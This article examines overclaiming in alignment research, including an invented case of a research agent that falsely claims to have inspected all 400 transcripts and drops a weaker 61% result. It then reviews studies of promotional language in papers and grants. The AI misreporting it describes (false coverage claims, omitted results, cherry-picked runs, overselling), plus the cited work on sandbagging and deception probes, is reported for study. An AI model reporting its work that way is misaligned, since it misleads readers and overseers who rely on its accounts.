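# Overclaiming when AI systems write and evaluate alignment research

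## What counts as overclaiming in alignment research

Overclaiming is stating more than the evidence supports. Researchers can overclaim about what they did, what they found or how broadly the finding applies, whether or not they mean to mislead. This has become a concern for AI safety because language models now run experiments, write up the results and review papers, and some of that work is about whether AI systems can be trusted.

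Alignment research studies how to make AI systems reliably pursue what their developers and users intend, and tests whether they do. One project might train a model to refuse dangerous requests, while another looks for signs that a model is lying. Research agents now do some of this work. They are AI systems that plan and run experiments with tools and then write the paper. A benchmark called *Into the Unknown* illustrates the job fairly well, though it covers fields like plasma physics and materials science. Each agent receives a recent paper, a task description and a computing environment, and must submit a follow-up paper and its full working directory. The saved code, logs and result files form an execution record of what the agent did. Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026) point out in *Beyond fabrication* that readers of an agent's report often never see any of this record.

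Journals and conferences normally use peer review, in which editors ask other researchers in the field to judge a paper before accepting it. An AI reviewer is a language model that does part of this job by scoring or criticising a paper. *RIGOURATE* (James, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) reports that recent machine-learning conferences have used language models as assistants, for instance to check reproducibility, but have kept them out of editorial decisions.

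Many of the models in these roles were trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare a model's answers and pick the ones they prefer. Developers use those choices to train a reward model, which predicts what people would prefer, and then train the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. The training therefore favours answers that look good to whoever is grading, and these are usually, but not always, good answers.

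### An invented example

In an invented example, a research agent tests a probe, a small classifier that tries to detect from a language model's internal activity whether the model's answer is deceptive. The agent has 400 transcripts from one model with 8 billion parameters (the numbers set by training). The probe flags 92% of the deceptive answers in those transcripts, but only 61% of those from a second model. The agent inspects only 250 of the 400 transcripts.

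The agent then reports that the method "detects deception in language models" with a detection rate of 92%, and that it inspected all 400 transcripts. The report does not mention the second model.

A drop like the one from 92% to 61% would not surprise anyone who works on probes. *Telling FIBS* (2026), a real study of probes for sabotage and deception, found detection weakest on the two models with the fewest active parameters. A reader who wants to use the probe on another model needs to know about results like these.

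### Four ways to go beyond the evidence

The clearest fault in the invented report is the sentence about the 400 transcripts, which describes work the agent did not do. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) tested for this kind of fault by asking coding agents to review a set of files and comparing each final report with the transcript of the agent's actions. By their lenient standard, an agent "touched" a file if it received at least one line found only in that file. An agent that missed some files could admit the gap in its report, not mention it, or claim a complete review. Smyth and colleagues call only a false claim of full coverage an "overclaim", but they count both silence and false claims as misleading.

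Their criterion does not depend on the quality of the work. Suppose the hypothetical agent labelled every transcript correctly, including the 150 it never opened. It would still have overclaimed, because its claim to have "inspected all 400" gives the reader a false reason to trust the labels.

Alfaqeeh and colleagues distinguish fabrication, where nobody ever produced the number, from misattribution, where the number is real but belongs to a different experiment, metric or run. Their annotators traced individual numbers in agents' papers back to the result files. One paper reported 0.1000 as the result for a particular encoder. That value occurs 24 times in the agent's files, so a search would find it, but the closest match is a configuration setting, and the annotators marked the claim as having the wrong source. When they found no source for a number, they did not call it fabricated, because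 an agent may compute a value and fail to save it.

Selection belongs with misattribution because both can mislead readers about what a number describes. Alfaqeeh and colleagues recount a case from another test, InnovationEval, in which agents ran many near-identical training runs and submitted the best result for each dataset. The agents disclosed this in passing or not at all. Every submitted figure came from a real run, but the best of many runs tends to look good partly by luck, so a reader who thinks there was only one run will be too impressed. In the invented report, 92% is the correct number for the 8-billion-parameter model, but the agent chose it over 61% as the figure for the method. It would be misattribution in the strict sense if the agent had printed 92% in a table row for the other model.

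"Detects deception in language models" has a different problem. Its scope, meaning the range of models, tasks and conditions it is said to apply to, is too broad, because the agent tested only two models and made a claim about all of them. NeurIPS, one of the main machine-learning conferences, asks authors in its *Paper Checklist* to match their claims to how far the results are likely to generalise. After reviewing 210 safety benchmarks, Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) complained in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* that the field describes resistance to specific prompts as if it were safety in general.

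Human alignment researchers also overgeneralise their findings. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau et al., 2025) discusses a well-known paper on "sandbagging", meaning deliberate underperformance on a test. The experimenters instructed or trained models to give wrong answers to certain questions, the models did so, and the paper warned governments and developers that they must recognise the problem of sandbagging. Summerfield and colleagues object that the results fit a more mundane hypothesis, that models tend to follow instructions. This seems a little hard on the original paper, since an evaluator has some reason to care that a model can underperform on command. But they are right that the experiment gives no evidence that models do so unasked.

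The missing 61% is an example of leaving out a result that weakens a claim. This is common in what medical researchers call spin, reporting that makes a result look more favourable than the data warrant. *'Spin' in published biomedical literature* (Chiu, Grundy and Bero, 2017) describes a sample of 43 wound-care trials in which 32 of the main texts reported at least one statistically nonsignificant outcome, but only 12 of the abstracts did. Every sentence in an abstract that omits such an outcome may still be true. A well-known omission in alignment research concerns OpenAI's report on GPT-4, which described the model trying to hire a worker through TaskRabbit, a site for odd jobs, and deceiving that worker to get past a test meant to keep bots out. Summerfield and colleagues note that people who repeat the story often leave out that a researcher suggested TaskRabbit and did the web browsing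 because the model could not.

Omission and widened scope are distinct faults. *Statistical Gems and Cautions From the Statistical Advisory Board*, guidance for a dental journal, draws much the same distinction between spin, which distorts the reading of the study itself, and extrapolation, which carries a finding beyond the population studied. In practice, omission often makes it easier to widen the scope. Few people would write "detects deception in language models" without qualification if they also reported the 61% figure.

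### The accurate version

An accurate report of the invented study would be duller than the original but much more useful. It might read: "The probe flagged 92% of the deceptive answers in 400 transcripts from one 8-billion-parameter model, and 61% of those from a second model. We inspected 250 of the 400 transcripts. We did not test other models."

It still omits how often the probe flags honest answers. A probe that flags everything catches 100% of deception. In *AgentDecept* (2026), a benchmark of deceptive behaviour in AI agents, a probe for falsification caught 56.8% of the relevant runs when the researchers allowed false alarms on 2% of neutral turns, but only 18.9% when they allowed 1%. So the 92% means little without the false-alarm rate. If the invented agent measured that rate and didn't report it, that is another omission. If it never measured the rate, it should say so in the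 report.

Some real probe papers are specific enough to show readers roughly how far their evidence extends. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) names Gemma 2 9B IT as its main model, states which experiment it repeats on the larger Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, and tests on ten deception datasets separate from the training data.

Even a carefully worded claim depends on someone's decision about which answers were deceptive. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) argues that researchers currently lack examples they can label with confidence. A model told to play a liar may just be following instructions, and a prompt may change what the model treats as true, so that an apparent lie is better understood as an honest answer. Strictly speaking, the invented probe flagged 92% of the answers that someone had labelled deceptive, and some of those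 labels may be wrong.

Much of alignment research measures stand-ins such as benchmark scores, because nobody can observe honesty or safety directly. The choice of stand-in can greatly change the result. *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments* (Khan and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) collected answers from 13 open models to the prompts of one safety benchmark, then scored the same answers with several benchmarks' methods. The benchmark's own method marked about 97% of the answers unsafe, while another benchmark's method marked about 12%.

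### Promotional tone, honest error and deception

Promotional language and overclaiming often occur together, but they are different. The invented report overclaims without using words like "groundbreaking" or "novel". An agent could also call its probe exciting and innovative, report both detection rates and the 250 transcripts, and claim nothing beyond its evidence. *Hype or not?* (Batalo, Shimomoto and Millar, 2025) defines hype as hyperbolic or subjective language that promotes research, and makes a related distinction between words of value, such as "innovative", and words of certainty, such as "might" or "causes". Adding "innovative" usually doesn't change what the author asserts, but replacing "might cause" with "causes" does.

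Whether a word is promotional depends on context. Batalo and colleagues had annotators read sentences from US grant applications, and the annotators judged "novel" promotional in 18 of 49 cases and legitimate in the rest. The researchers also acknowledge that penicillin really was revolutionary. Counting adjectives can show that a literature has become more enthusiastic, but showing that its claims are overstated requires comparing them with the results.

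An error is honest because of how it came about, and it can still be an overclaim. If the invented agent claimed to have opened all 400 transcripts because of a faulty log, its claim would exceed the evidence and mislead readers just as much. Many errors, though, are not overclaims. An agent that typed 29% instead of 92% would have made a serious mistake, but it would have understated its probe's performance.

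The difference matters most when someone has to assign blame. US rules on federally funded health research define misconduct as fabrication, falsification or plagiarism, and exclude honest error. The Office of Research Integrity's definition of falsification includes omitting results so that the research record is inaccurate, so dropping the second model on purpose could qualify. To help distinguish misconduct from error, the Office's *Honest Error* (2025) suggests asking whether the problem happened once or is part of a pattern, and whether most of the errors pushed the data towards the hypothesis. These are sensible questions to ask about AI agents too. All three faults in the invented report make the probe look better. Three faults are weak evidence, since a fair coin lands heads three times in a row one time in eight, but thirty faults in the same direction would be hard to explain as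 carelessness.

The standard for deliberate deception is higher still. Smith and colleagues reserve "strategic deception" for systematic attempts to cause a false belief in order to bring about some outcome, which excludes mere mistakes and hallucinations. It is far from clear that overclaiming agents meet this standard. In Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, Ryan Greenblatt reports that AI systems frequently oversell their work and play down problems, but that he has not seen them lie in a direct and obviously intentional way. When he asked a model whether it had completed the full instructions, it typically admitted at once that it had not. Greenblatt sees this as evidence both for and against deception, because the model did not lie when asked but may have known at some level that the work was unfinished. His evidence is mostly his own experience with two older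 Anthropic models on unusually hard tasks.

Because the definition leaves out motive, evaluators don't have to judge what an agent was trying to do, which nobody can yet do with much confidence. They can instead use the execution record to check, for example, whether the agent opened 250 transcripts or 400. The drawback is that a sloppy agent and a scheming one receive the same label, although the scheming one would be much more worrying.

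Agents do not always overclaim. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) found from the agents' logs and code that they had started with more marketable claims and dropped them in favour of negative results. Seven of eleven people had expected the opposite, that the agent would cherry-pick its results or "p-hack" (try analyses until one came out statistically significant).

Overclaiming also comes in degrees, so it is hard to count. James and colleagues observe that overstated claims in papers are rarely outright false, and they score each claim from 0 to 1 by how far its wording exceeds the paper's own evidence. A judge who must give a yes-or-no label has to choose a cutoff on that scale, and different judges choose different cutoffs. In *K-Bench* (2026), a test of AI agents on real scientific requests, three judges assessed every run. At least one judge found overclaiming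 in 54.4% of runs, while all three found it in 12.9%.

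## How much more promotional scientific writing has become

Measuring overclaiming is slow, because someone has to compare each claim with its evidence. Counting promotional words is much easier, and researchers have done it for millions of abstracts of papers and grant applications. Nearly all of these counts have risen, but it is less clear what the increase implies about overclaiming.

### Forty years of word counts

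The best-known count is by Vinkers, Tijdink and Otte (2015), in *Use of positive and negative words in scientific PubMed abstracts*. They chose 25 positive words, such as "novel", "robust" and "unprecedented", and calculated the share of each year's records in PubMed, a database of biomedical papers, that had at least one of these words in the title or abstract. That share rose from an average of 2.0% in 1974–80 to 17.5% in 2014. The paper calls this a relative increase of 880%, but 17.5 is 8.75 times 2.0, which is an increase of 775%.

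In checks on their result, Vinkers and colleagues found that neutral words such as "blood" and "kidney" did not become more common, and that use of the positive words in published books rose by only 46% between 1975 and 2009. But negative words such as "disappointing" rose from 1.3% of records to 3.2%, so part of the change may be a taste for stronger judgments of every kind.

Researchers who choose a list of promotional words by hand may pick the ones they expect to have become more common. In *Trends in the Use of Promotional Language (Hype) in Abstracts*, Millar, Batalo and Budgell (2022) instead drew their words from 901,717 abstracts of successful applications to the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research. They found 1,888 adjectives whose frequency differed significantly between 1985 and 2020. Two of the researchers then read sentences from 2020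 and kept an adjective if more than 30% of its uses were promotional, meaning that the writer could have deleted the word or replaced it with a neutral one without changing the information. Of the 139 adjectives they kept, 130 had become more frequent. The share of abstracts containing at least one of these adjectives rose from 72% in 1985 to 97% in 2020.

The average increase for those 130 adjectives was 1,378%, but rare words inflate that figure. "Sustainable", which appeared once in 1985, rose by 25,157%. A better measure of scale is the net increase across all 139 adjectives, which was about 7,000 per million words, or roughly three extra promotional adjectives in a 400-word abstract. Applicants wrote "critical" and "key" more often and "important" and "major" less often, but did not use more adjectives overall.

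The method also biases the result towards growth. The coders read sentences from 2020, so they were unlikely to list adjectives that applicants had used to sell their work in 1985 but had since abandoned. This probably doesn't explain the whole rise, but it makes "130 of 139" weaker evidence than it appears.

In *Promotional Language (Hype) in Abstracts of Publications*, the same team (Millar, Batalo and Budgell, 2023) then searched for the 139 adjectives in 2,394,480 journal abstracts that reported NIH-funded research. They found that 133 had become more frequent. The net increase was about 5,200 per million words, or one extra promotional adjective in a 200-word abstract. They note that the NIH's own funding announcements use 138 of the 139 adjectives, and they suggest that researchers carry phrases from their grant applications into their papers. This suggestion is plausible, since people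 reuse their own text, but the main evidence for it is that the yearly frequencies in applications and papers correlate for 128 of the adjectives. Two quantities that both rise for 35 years will correlate whatever the cause. The analysis also compared applications and papers from the same year, so it cannot show that the applications changed first.

The list works less well in some fields than in others. *Increasing Use of Promotional Language in Orthopaedic Surgery Abstracts*, a study of 112,916 abstracts, found that only 87 of the 139 adjectives had become more frequent. Even so, the average abstract contained 1.1 of them in 1985 and 2.6 in 2020.

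### The faster rise since 2023

The studies above all end before ChatGPT's release in November 2022. *Shifting norms in scholarly publications* (Cunningham, Smyth and Smyth, 2025) applied the 139-word list to about 17 million papers published between 2000 and 2024, in 23 fields from medicine to philosophy. It divided the number of listed words by the length of the abstract, so that longer abstracts would not automatically score higher. The rate rose in every field, and rose faster from 2023. Computer science overtook business as the field with the highest rate.

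To see whether AI writing tools were involved, Cunningham and colleagues scored each abstract by its use of 300 words that are much more common in AI-generated abstracts than in human ones. Among recent papers in computer science, mathematics, medicine and physics, the quarter with the highest scores used promotional words about 30% more often than the quarter with the lowest.

That figure is hard to interpret because the two word lists overlap. "Groundbreaking" is one of the ten strongest AI words and also one of the 139 promotional adjectives, so an abstract that contains it scores higher on both measures no matter who wrote it. Running the same comparison on papers from 2015 would show how much of the gap appears without AI. Lists of AI words also go out of date. Thelwall (2026), in *Have LLM-associated terms increased in article full texts in all fields?*, found that some of these terms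 became less common between 2024 and 2025 while others kept spreading.

Hedges are words or phrases that limit a claim or mark uncertainty, such as "may" or "in this sample". They matter more than adjectives for overclaiming, because deleting a hedge usually changes the claim.

The evidence on hedges is mixed. *SciZoom* (Jang, Lee and Choi, 2026) compared machine-learning conference papers from before and after ChatGPT's release and found a 23% decline in hedging, which it links to AI-assisted writing. However, about a third of the later papers come from ICML and EMNLP, two conferences with no papers in the earlier group, so the different mix of conferences may explain some of the decline.

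Hubarava and Ineichen (2026), in *Accelerated Drift of Scientific Prose in the LLM Era*, used a more careful design that accounts for existing trends. They fitted a trend line to each feature of 638,937 preprint abstracts and tested whether its slope changed in November 2022. (Preprints are papers that authors post online, usually before peer review.) The slope for hedging shifted downwards in AI, statistics and quantitative biology, but upwards in medicine. The use of certainty words accelerated in statistics and medicine, with no clear change in the other two fields. They found no universal shift towards assertiveness, and they do not claim that AI caused the changes they did find. Their data run to April 2026, so this is some of the most recent evidence.

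### What word lists and classifiers miss

Counting words from a list ignores their context. "Significant" is on the list of 139 because grant applicants mostly use it to mean "important", but in journal abstracts it usually refers to a statistical test. *Expressive Punctuation and Subjective Adjectives in Biomedical Abstracts for Scholarly Communication* (Furuse, 2026) counts words such as "surprising" and "excited" in 23.6 million abstracts and warns that "excited" can describe an electronic state. Counting also misses boasts that use none of the listed words, such as the claim in the invented report that a probe "detects deception in language models".

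A trained classifier can do better because it learns from whole sentences that people have labelled. Batalo and colleagues wrote six-step guidelines for this labelling. The annotator begins by checking whether the adjective expresses a positive judgment, which "first" in "first step" does not. A positive adjective can count as hype if it is hyperbolic in itself, like "revolutionary", if deleting it would not change the content, if another word strengthens it, as in "truly novel", or if it is stacked with similar adjectives. If the case is still unclear, the annotator considers the tone of the rest of the sentence.

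Even with these guidelines, three annotators initially disagreed about 119 of 550 sentences. They settled 106 by discussion and discarded the other 13. Batalo and colleagues then trained several models on most of the labelled sentences and tested them on the remaining 108. The best model, a version of the small language model BERT, labelled 86.1% of the test sentences correctly. A person who had not seen the guidelines labelled 82.4% correctly, a difference of four sentences. Labelling every sentence "hype" would have scored 73.1%.

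The guidelines also make some of the task easy. Annotators labelled all 200 sentences with "revolutionary", "groundbreaking", "unparalleled" or "unprecedented" as hype, and these make up more than a third of the final set. The classifier was trained on only 11 adjectives, all to do with novelty and all from grant applications. A more basic problem is that it is given a single sentence without the results, so it would still label "revolutionary" as hype if a treatment really did halve deaths.

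### Comparing an abstract with rewritten versions

Researchers can separate tone from results by holding the results fixed and varying the writing. *Counterfactual LLM-based Framework for Measuring Rhetorical Style* (Qiu, Chen and Li, 2025) did this for 8,485 papers submitted to ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, between 2017 and 2025.

For each paper, a language model extracted the methods, experiments and results and left out the surrounding narrative. A model then wrote 30 new abstracts from that material, each in the style of a different persona, such as an overly cautious statistician, a sleep-deprived PhD student or a well-known researcher like Geoffrey Hinton. Each new abstract had to be within 15 words of the original's length.

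The next step was to work out how bold each persona was. For every pair of personas, the researchers took 20 papers and asked the language model GPT-4o which of the two abstracts made the stronger, more sensationalised claims. Thirty personas form 435 pairs, so this required 8,700 comparisons. Qiu and colleagues converted the wins and losses into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, a standard way of ranking competitors from the results of individual contests. It gives each persona a strength, written π, and assumes that persona A beats persona B with probability

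π_A / (π_A + π_B)

The strengths are fitted to make the observed wins and losses as likely as possible, and a persona's score is the natural logarithm of its strength. For example, the PhD student scored 0.98 and the statistician −1.84. The student is therefore about 17 times as strong, and the student's abstract should beat the statistician's about 94% of the time.

Finally, GPT-4o compared each paper's real abstract with its 30 rewrites, and the researchers used the same formula to place the real abstract on the scale. An abstract that won all 30 comparisons would otherwise get an infinite score, so they added a statistical assumption that pulls extreme scores towards the middle. The real abstracts scored between −4.74 and 4.53.

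To check GPT-4o's judgments, Qiu and colleagues recruited 42 people with computer-science degrees to judge 69 of the pairs. The majority view matched GPT-4o's in 88.4% of them, which is good agreement, although only 24 of the pairs included a real abstract. Both the people and GPT-4o were judging which abstract made stronger claims. Neither saw the results, so they could not judge which abstract claimed more than the results supported.

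Qiu first tried to measure overclaiming directly, according to *Measuring AI Hype*, an account from MIDAS, a data-science institute at the University of Michigan. Qiu gave a model each paper's abstract, methods and results and asked it to rate the overclaiming from 1 to 10. Most of the ratings were 2 or 3, regardless of the paper, and Qiu concluded that the model lacked the expertise to tell whether the results supported the claims. Qiu also asked a model for a series of rewrites ranging from cautious to promotional, but the intermediate versions came out much like the extremes. Personas worked better, apparently because a persona such as a tired student specifies a recognizable writing style, which "promotional level five" does not.

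The clustered ratings may be partly right, since most papers may overclaim a little, but ratings that hardly vary are not much use for comparing papers. The pairwise comparisons worked, and their prompt also asked which abstract was overclaiming more. But only the direct ratings let the model check the claims against the results, so the pairwise comparisons measure how bold an abstract's claims are.

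The average boldness score fell slightly from 2018 to 2022, then rose sharply after 2023. The earlier fall is a little surprising because Cunningham and colleagues found promotional words spreading in every field over the long run. Boldness evidently does not always rise with the number of promotional words.

Qiu and colleagues attribute the later rise largely to AI writing tools. They sorted 2,000 abstracts from 2024 and 2025 into ten equal groups by boldness and estimated how much of each group's text was AI-generated. The estimate was 20.9% for the boldest tenth and 9.0% for the least bold. The overall pattern is clear, although the increase is not quite monotonic, as the paper describes it. For instance, the estimate dips from 11.1% to 10.0% between the second and third groups. They also checked whether bold writing alone raises the estimate. For abstracts from 2017 to 2023, the estimate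 was close to zero, even in the boldest tenth. This check makes their evidence considerably stronger than a comparison of two overlapping word lists.

It still doesn't show that AI "largely" drove the rise. The estimates average about 15% across the ten groups, so AI-written text would have to be far bolder than the rest to account for most of the change. Authors who are keen to promote their work may also be quicker to use AI.

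Bolder abstracts attracted more attention. An extra point of boldness was associated with about 24 more citations and three more posts in news outlets and blogs, after the researchers controlled for reviewers' average rating, subfield and year. An extra point in reviewers' average rating was associated with about 89 more citations. The researchers did not control for the authors' fame, which could plausibly bring both confidence and citations. Reviewers' ratings had almost no correlation with boldness (−0.015).

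### From tone to overclaiming

Scientific writing may have become bolder because results have improved. Vinkers and colleagues say they cannot rule this out, although it is hard to believe that better science accounts for a nearly ninefold rise. The persona method handles this objection better than word counts because it compares each abstract with rewrites based on the same results. But its scores don't show whether an abstract's claims exceed the evidence. A high score means that the abstract is bolder than most of the rewrites, some of which may also overclaim.

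Promotional words also lose their force as more papers use them. The Scientist quotes Vinkers as saying, "If everything is 'robust' and 'novel,' then there is no distinction." This criticism is fair, and it also implies that experienced readers may learn to discount the words. If they do, an abstract from 2014 with "novel" in it might leave them with much the same impression as an abstract from 1980 without it.

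Millar et al. and Batalo et al. both count as hype words that a writer could delete without changing the information, so most of these words add little to what the author asserts. There are exceptions, such as "unprecedented", which means that nobody has done the thing before. Overall, the counts are good evidence that scientists increasingly advertise their work, but only weak evidence that they increasingly misreport it.

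Experiments can test whether AI makes scientific writing bolder, which correlations between boldness and AI use cannot establish. *What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?* (2026) compares published computational linguistics papers with text from generation experiments and attributes changes in writing practices to AI use, but it examines style broadly, not promotion in particular. *Paper Pilot* (2026) reports a more direct test, in which researchers gave two language models cautious paragraphs with the supporting data and asked for versions "more polished and compelling for a top-tier journal". All 45 revisions drifted, which the researchers defined as adding unsupported numbers, adding comparative or promotional terms, or removing hedges.

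The test was small, the paragraphs were synthetic, and asking for "compelling" prose encourages stronger claims, though a busy author might well make that request. The researchers also tried rules meant to keep the revisions tied to the evidence. These helped, but the models still removed 40 hedges in total, making cautious statements firmer without adding a new number or comparison. Checking for promotional adjectives would miss these changes, even though they alter what the paper claims.

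## Whether human reviewers reward promotional writing

Promotional writing may have spread because it appeals to reviewers, who help decide which projects get funded and which papers get published. There is reasonable evidence that promotional grant applications succeed more often, but much less evidence that promotional papers do. Most of the evidence is correlational, so it doesn't establish whether the wording caused the success.

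### Grant applications

Researchers who study only successful grant applications can't tell whether promotional language helped, because they have no failures for comparison. For *Promotional Language and the Adoption of Innovative Ideas in Science*, Peng, Qiu and colleagues (2024) obtained the full text of both successful and unsuccessful applications: 13,520 to the Novo Nordisk Foundation, a large private funder in Denmark, and 3,210 from one American research university, of which 2,649 went to the NIH and 561 to the National Science Foundation (NSF). They calculated the percentage of words in each application that appear on the list of 139 promotional adjectives described above. The median was about 1%, or one promotional word every four sentences.

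They then estimated how the odds of funding (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) varied with that percentage. Their model controlled for the applicant's publications, citations and earlier grants, among other things. At the Novo Nordisk Foundation, each extra percentage point of promotional words went with 46% higher odds of funding. The estimated chance of funding rose from 11% at the lowest percentage in the data to 21% at the highest. The NIH and NSF applications showed a similar but less certain pattern, with odds about 34% higher per percentage point.

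The near-doubling from 11% to 21% compares applications at the extremes. Most applications differ much less in how promotional they are, with a standard deviation of about 0.4 percentage points. The model's estimated chance of funding was 14.8% for an application with the median amount of promotion and about 17% for one that was a standard deviation more promotional. That gain of about two percentage points is much smaller than a doubling, though many applicants would welcome it.

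A second study, *Use of Promotional Language in Grant Applications and Grant Success* (Qiu, Peng and colleagues, 2024), covered only biomedical applications, 9,096 to the Novo Nordisk Foundation and 2,439 to the NIH. Each extra percentage point of promotional language was associated with 47% higher odds of funding at the foundation and 51% at the NIH, though the NIH estimate is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from 10% to 111%. (Huilian Sophie Qiu led this study. Jingyi Qiu led the one on boldness at ICLR.)

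In the raw data, funded applications used only slightly more promotional words than rejected ones. These words made up 1.02% of funded applications and 0.98% of rejected ones at the Novo Nordisk Foundation, and 0.93% and 0.89% at the NIH. In an application of average length, the difference is about one word at the foundation and three or four at the NIH. Applicants' academic records and previous grants explained much more of the variation in who got funded than promotional language did.

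The second study is probably not an independent replication. The two studies share four authors and use applications to the same foundation from the same years. The second study's NIH applications came from Northwestern University, where most of the authors worked, and many of those applications may also be in the first study.

The second study also found that the youngest applicants used more promotional words than the oldest (1.2% against 0.8%), and that men used slightly more than women (1.0% against 0.9%), though not in the youngest group. Applicants who requested the largest sums used more than those who requested the smallest (1.1% against 0.9%). The researchers controlled for age, gender and the sum requested, so these differences alone don't explain the link with funding. But they could not control for everything. For example, help from a professional grant writer might make an application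 both better and more promotional.

### Papers under review

Evidence on papers is harder to get, because most journals keep their reviews private. In 2016, however, *Nature Communications* began publishing reviewers' comments on accepted papers whose authors agreed. *Examining the Cognitive Gap Between Authors and Peer Reviewers on Academic Paper Novelty* (Yang and Zhang, 2026) analysed 15,328 of the journal's papers from 2016 to 2021. It used a language model to find the sentences in which authors advertised their contribution, then measured how much of the introduction those sentences took up and how many promotional words they contained.

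Yang and Zhang also measured how novel each paper was and how novel its reviewers thought it was. For the first, they used an index that gives a high score to papers that cite unusual combinations of journals. For the second, they searched the reviews for sentences about novelty. They scored a sentence 2 if it had a positive word such as "highly", −1 if it had a negative word such as "lack", and 1 otherwise.

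Among the most novel third of papers, reviewers gave higher scores to those with more promotional introductions, but there was no significant link in either of the other thirds. Even in the most novel third the link was weak, since the whole model, including field, year and number of authors, explained only about 1.3% of the variation in scores. Yang and Zhang fitted a separate model to each third and did not report a test of whether the results differed, so it is safer to conclude that very novel papers benefit a little than that they are the only ones that do.

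The scoring method makes even this uncertain. A bland sentence about novelty adds a point, so a paper can score higher just because its reviewers discussed novelty more. A promotional introduction might well prompt more discussion of novelty without making reviewers more favourable.

Reviewers disagreed more about moderately novel papers when the papers used more promotional words. Yang and Zhang suggest that the evidence of novelty in these papers is ambiguous, so the wording may influence some reviewers. This is plausible, but they gave a reviewer who did not mention novelty a score of zero, so two reviewers could count as disagreeing when one praised the novelty and the other did not mention it. In ICLR reviews, Qiu and colleagues found no link between how bold an abstract was and how much its reviewers' ratings varied.

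Yang and Zhang also write that excessive promotion "backfires" for less novel papers, but their results don't support this. The estimates for the least novel third are slightly positive and not statistically significant.

The biggest limitation is that the journal had accepted every paper in the sample. Reviewers disputed the novelty of the results in only about 0.8% of the papers that promoted it. We can't tell from this sample whether reviewers blocked the most overhyped submissions or whether hype helped some mediocre ones get accepted. The introductions are also the published versions, which authors may have toned down after criticism. This is probably a minor problem, because Yang and Zhang compared 50 papers with their earlier preprints and found the material on novelty largely unchanged in more than 80% of them.

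The ICLR data are better evidence on this question because they include rejected submissions, and in them boldness had almost no correlation with reviewers' ratings. Qiu and colleagues explain that reviewers read the whole paper and that the conference's criteria do not include style. The boldness of an abstract probably makes little difference to ICLR reviewers. A correlation near zero could still hide an effect if researchers wrote bolder abstracts to compensate for weak papers and reviewers rewarded the boldness just enough to cancel out the weakness, but this would be quite a coincidence.

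### Experiments on readers of abstracts

Randomised experiments avoid the problem of hidden differences between authors because they assign readers to versions at random. The best known is the SPIIN trial, which Boutron, Altman and colleagues (2014) report in *Impact of Spin in the Abstracts of Articles Reporting Results*. They chose published cancer trials whose main outcome was not statistically significant but whose abstract put a favourable spin on the results. They then rewrote each abstract without the spin and randomly assigned 300 clinicians to read one version or the other.

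The clinicians rated how likely the treatment was to benefit patients on a scale from 0 to 10. According to The ASCO Post's *Abstract 'Spin' Affects Interpretation of Trial Outcome*, the average was 3.6 for abstracts with spin and 2.9 for those without. The difference of 0.71 had a 95% confidence interval from 0.07 to 1.35, so the true effect could be anything from negligible to fairly important. Clinicians who read the spun abstracts also rated the trials as less rigorous (4.5 against 5.1) but were more interested in reading the full article (5.1 against 4.3). As a group, they seem to have noticed that something was wrong but still formed a better opinion of the treatment.

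SPIIN tested more than the effect of enthusiastic wording. Some of the original abstracts failed to identify the main outcome, reported it incompletely or drew attention to a more favourable secondary result. The two groups of clinicians therefore had different information, and the spun abstracts may have misled clinicians mainly by omission.

A later trial, *Influence of Overstated Abstract Conclusions on Clinicians* (Shinohara, Aoki and colleagues, 2017), kept the information the same. It randomly assigned 622 Japanese primary care physicians to read abstracts of psychiatric trials with either overstated or accurate conclusions. The methods and results sections of both versions clearly reported the main outcomes. For example, one original conclusion was that the treatment produced an earlier response, while the rewritten conclusion was that it was no more effective than the alternative.

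When the physicians could see the results, the overstated conclusions had little effect on how they rated the treatment's benefit. The ratings differed by 0.07 points out of 10, with a confidence interval from −0.28 to 0.42. The physicians also rated the overstated conclusions almost a full point lower for validity.

This does not strictly contradict SPIIN, since the confidence intervals overlap and the trials recruited different kinds of doctors. But both results would make sense if readers can discount an inflated conclusion when they have the numbers to check it against. If so, leaving the 61% detection rate out of the invented report on the deception probe would do more harm than calling the probe "groundbreaking".

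A smaller experiment, *Do declarative titles affect readers' perceptions of research findings?* (Wager, Altman and colleagues, 2016), gave 144 doctors and students an abstract about a fictitious drug. Half saw a title stating that the drug "reduces pain", and half saw a neutral title. Here too, the assertive wording did not make readers more confident that the drug worked, although the experiment could have missed a small effect.

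Most of these readers judged a treatment from an abstract in a few minutes, without having to decide whether a paper deserved publication, as a peer reviewer does. Reviewers who have the full report may be harder to mislead. *Peer review reduces spin in PCORI research reports*, a study of reports to an American funder of health research, gives some support for this.

### Whether promotion misleads reviewers or informs them

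Promotional wording that helps applicants win grants would be worrying if it led reviewers to overrate weak proposals, but it might be useful if it helped them recognise good ones. Peng and colleagues favour the second explanation. In Kellogg Insight's *Unique. Revolutionary. Fundamental. A Little Hype Can Help Scientists Win Grants* (2024), Brian Uzzi, one of the researchers, argues that promotional language draws attention to important things that a reader might otherwise miss. Asked whether scientists should deliberately use more of it, Uzzi answers, "I would say yes."

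Part of the argument is that promotional applications really are more innovative. Peng and colleagues measured novelty with the same kind of reference-based index as Yang and Zhang, and found that it rose with the percentage of promotional words. Kellogg Insight reports that applications with 2% promotional words were 54% more innovative than average. This figure is misleading because it compares the model's prediction for such an application (12.3) with the median score in the data (7.99). The model predicted 11.0 for an application with an ordinary 1% of promotional words, so doubling that percentage was associated with an increase of about 12% in the predicted score.

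Measured novelty did not significantly predict which Novo Nordisk applications were funded. If promotion won grants by making novelty visible, we would expect the more novel applications to do at least somewhat better. Peng and colleagues could reply that reviewers tend to resist novel ideas and that promotion offsets this resistance. That explanation can be tested, because it predicts that promotion should help novel applications more than conventional ones.

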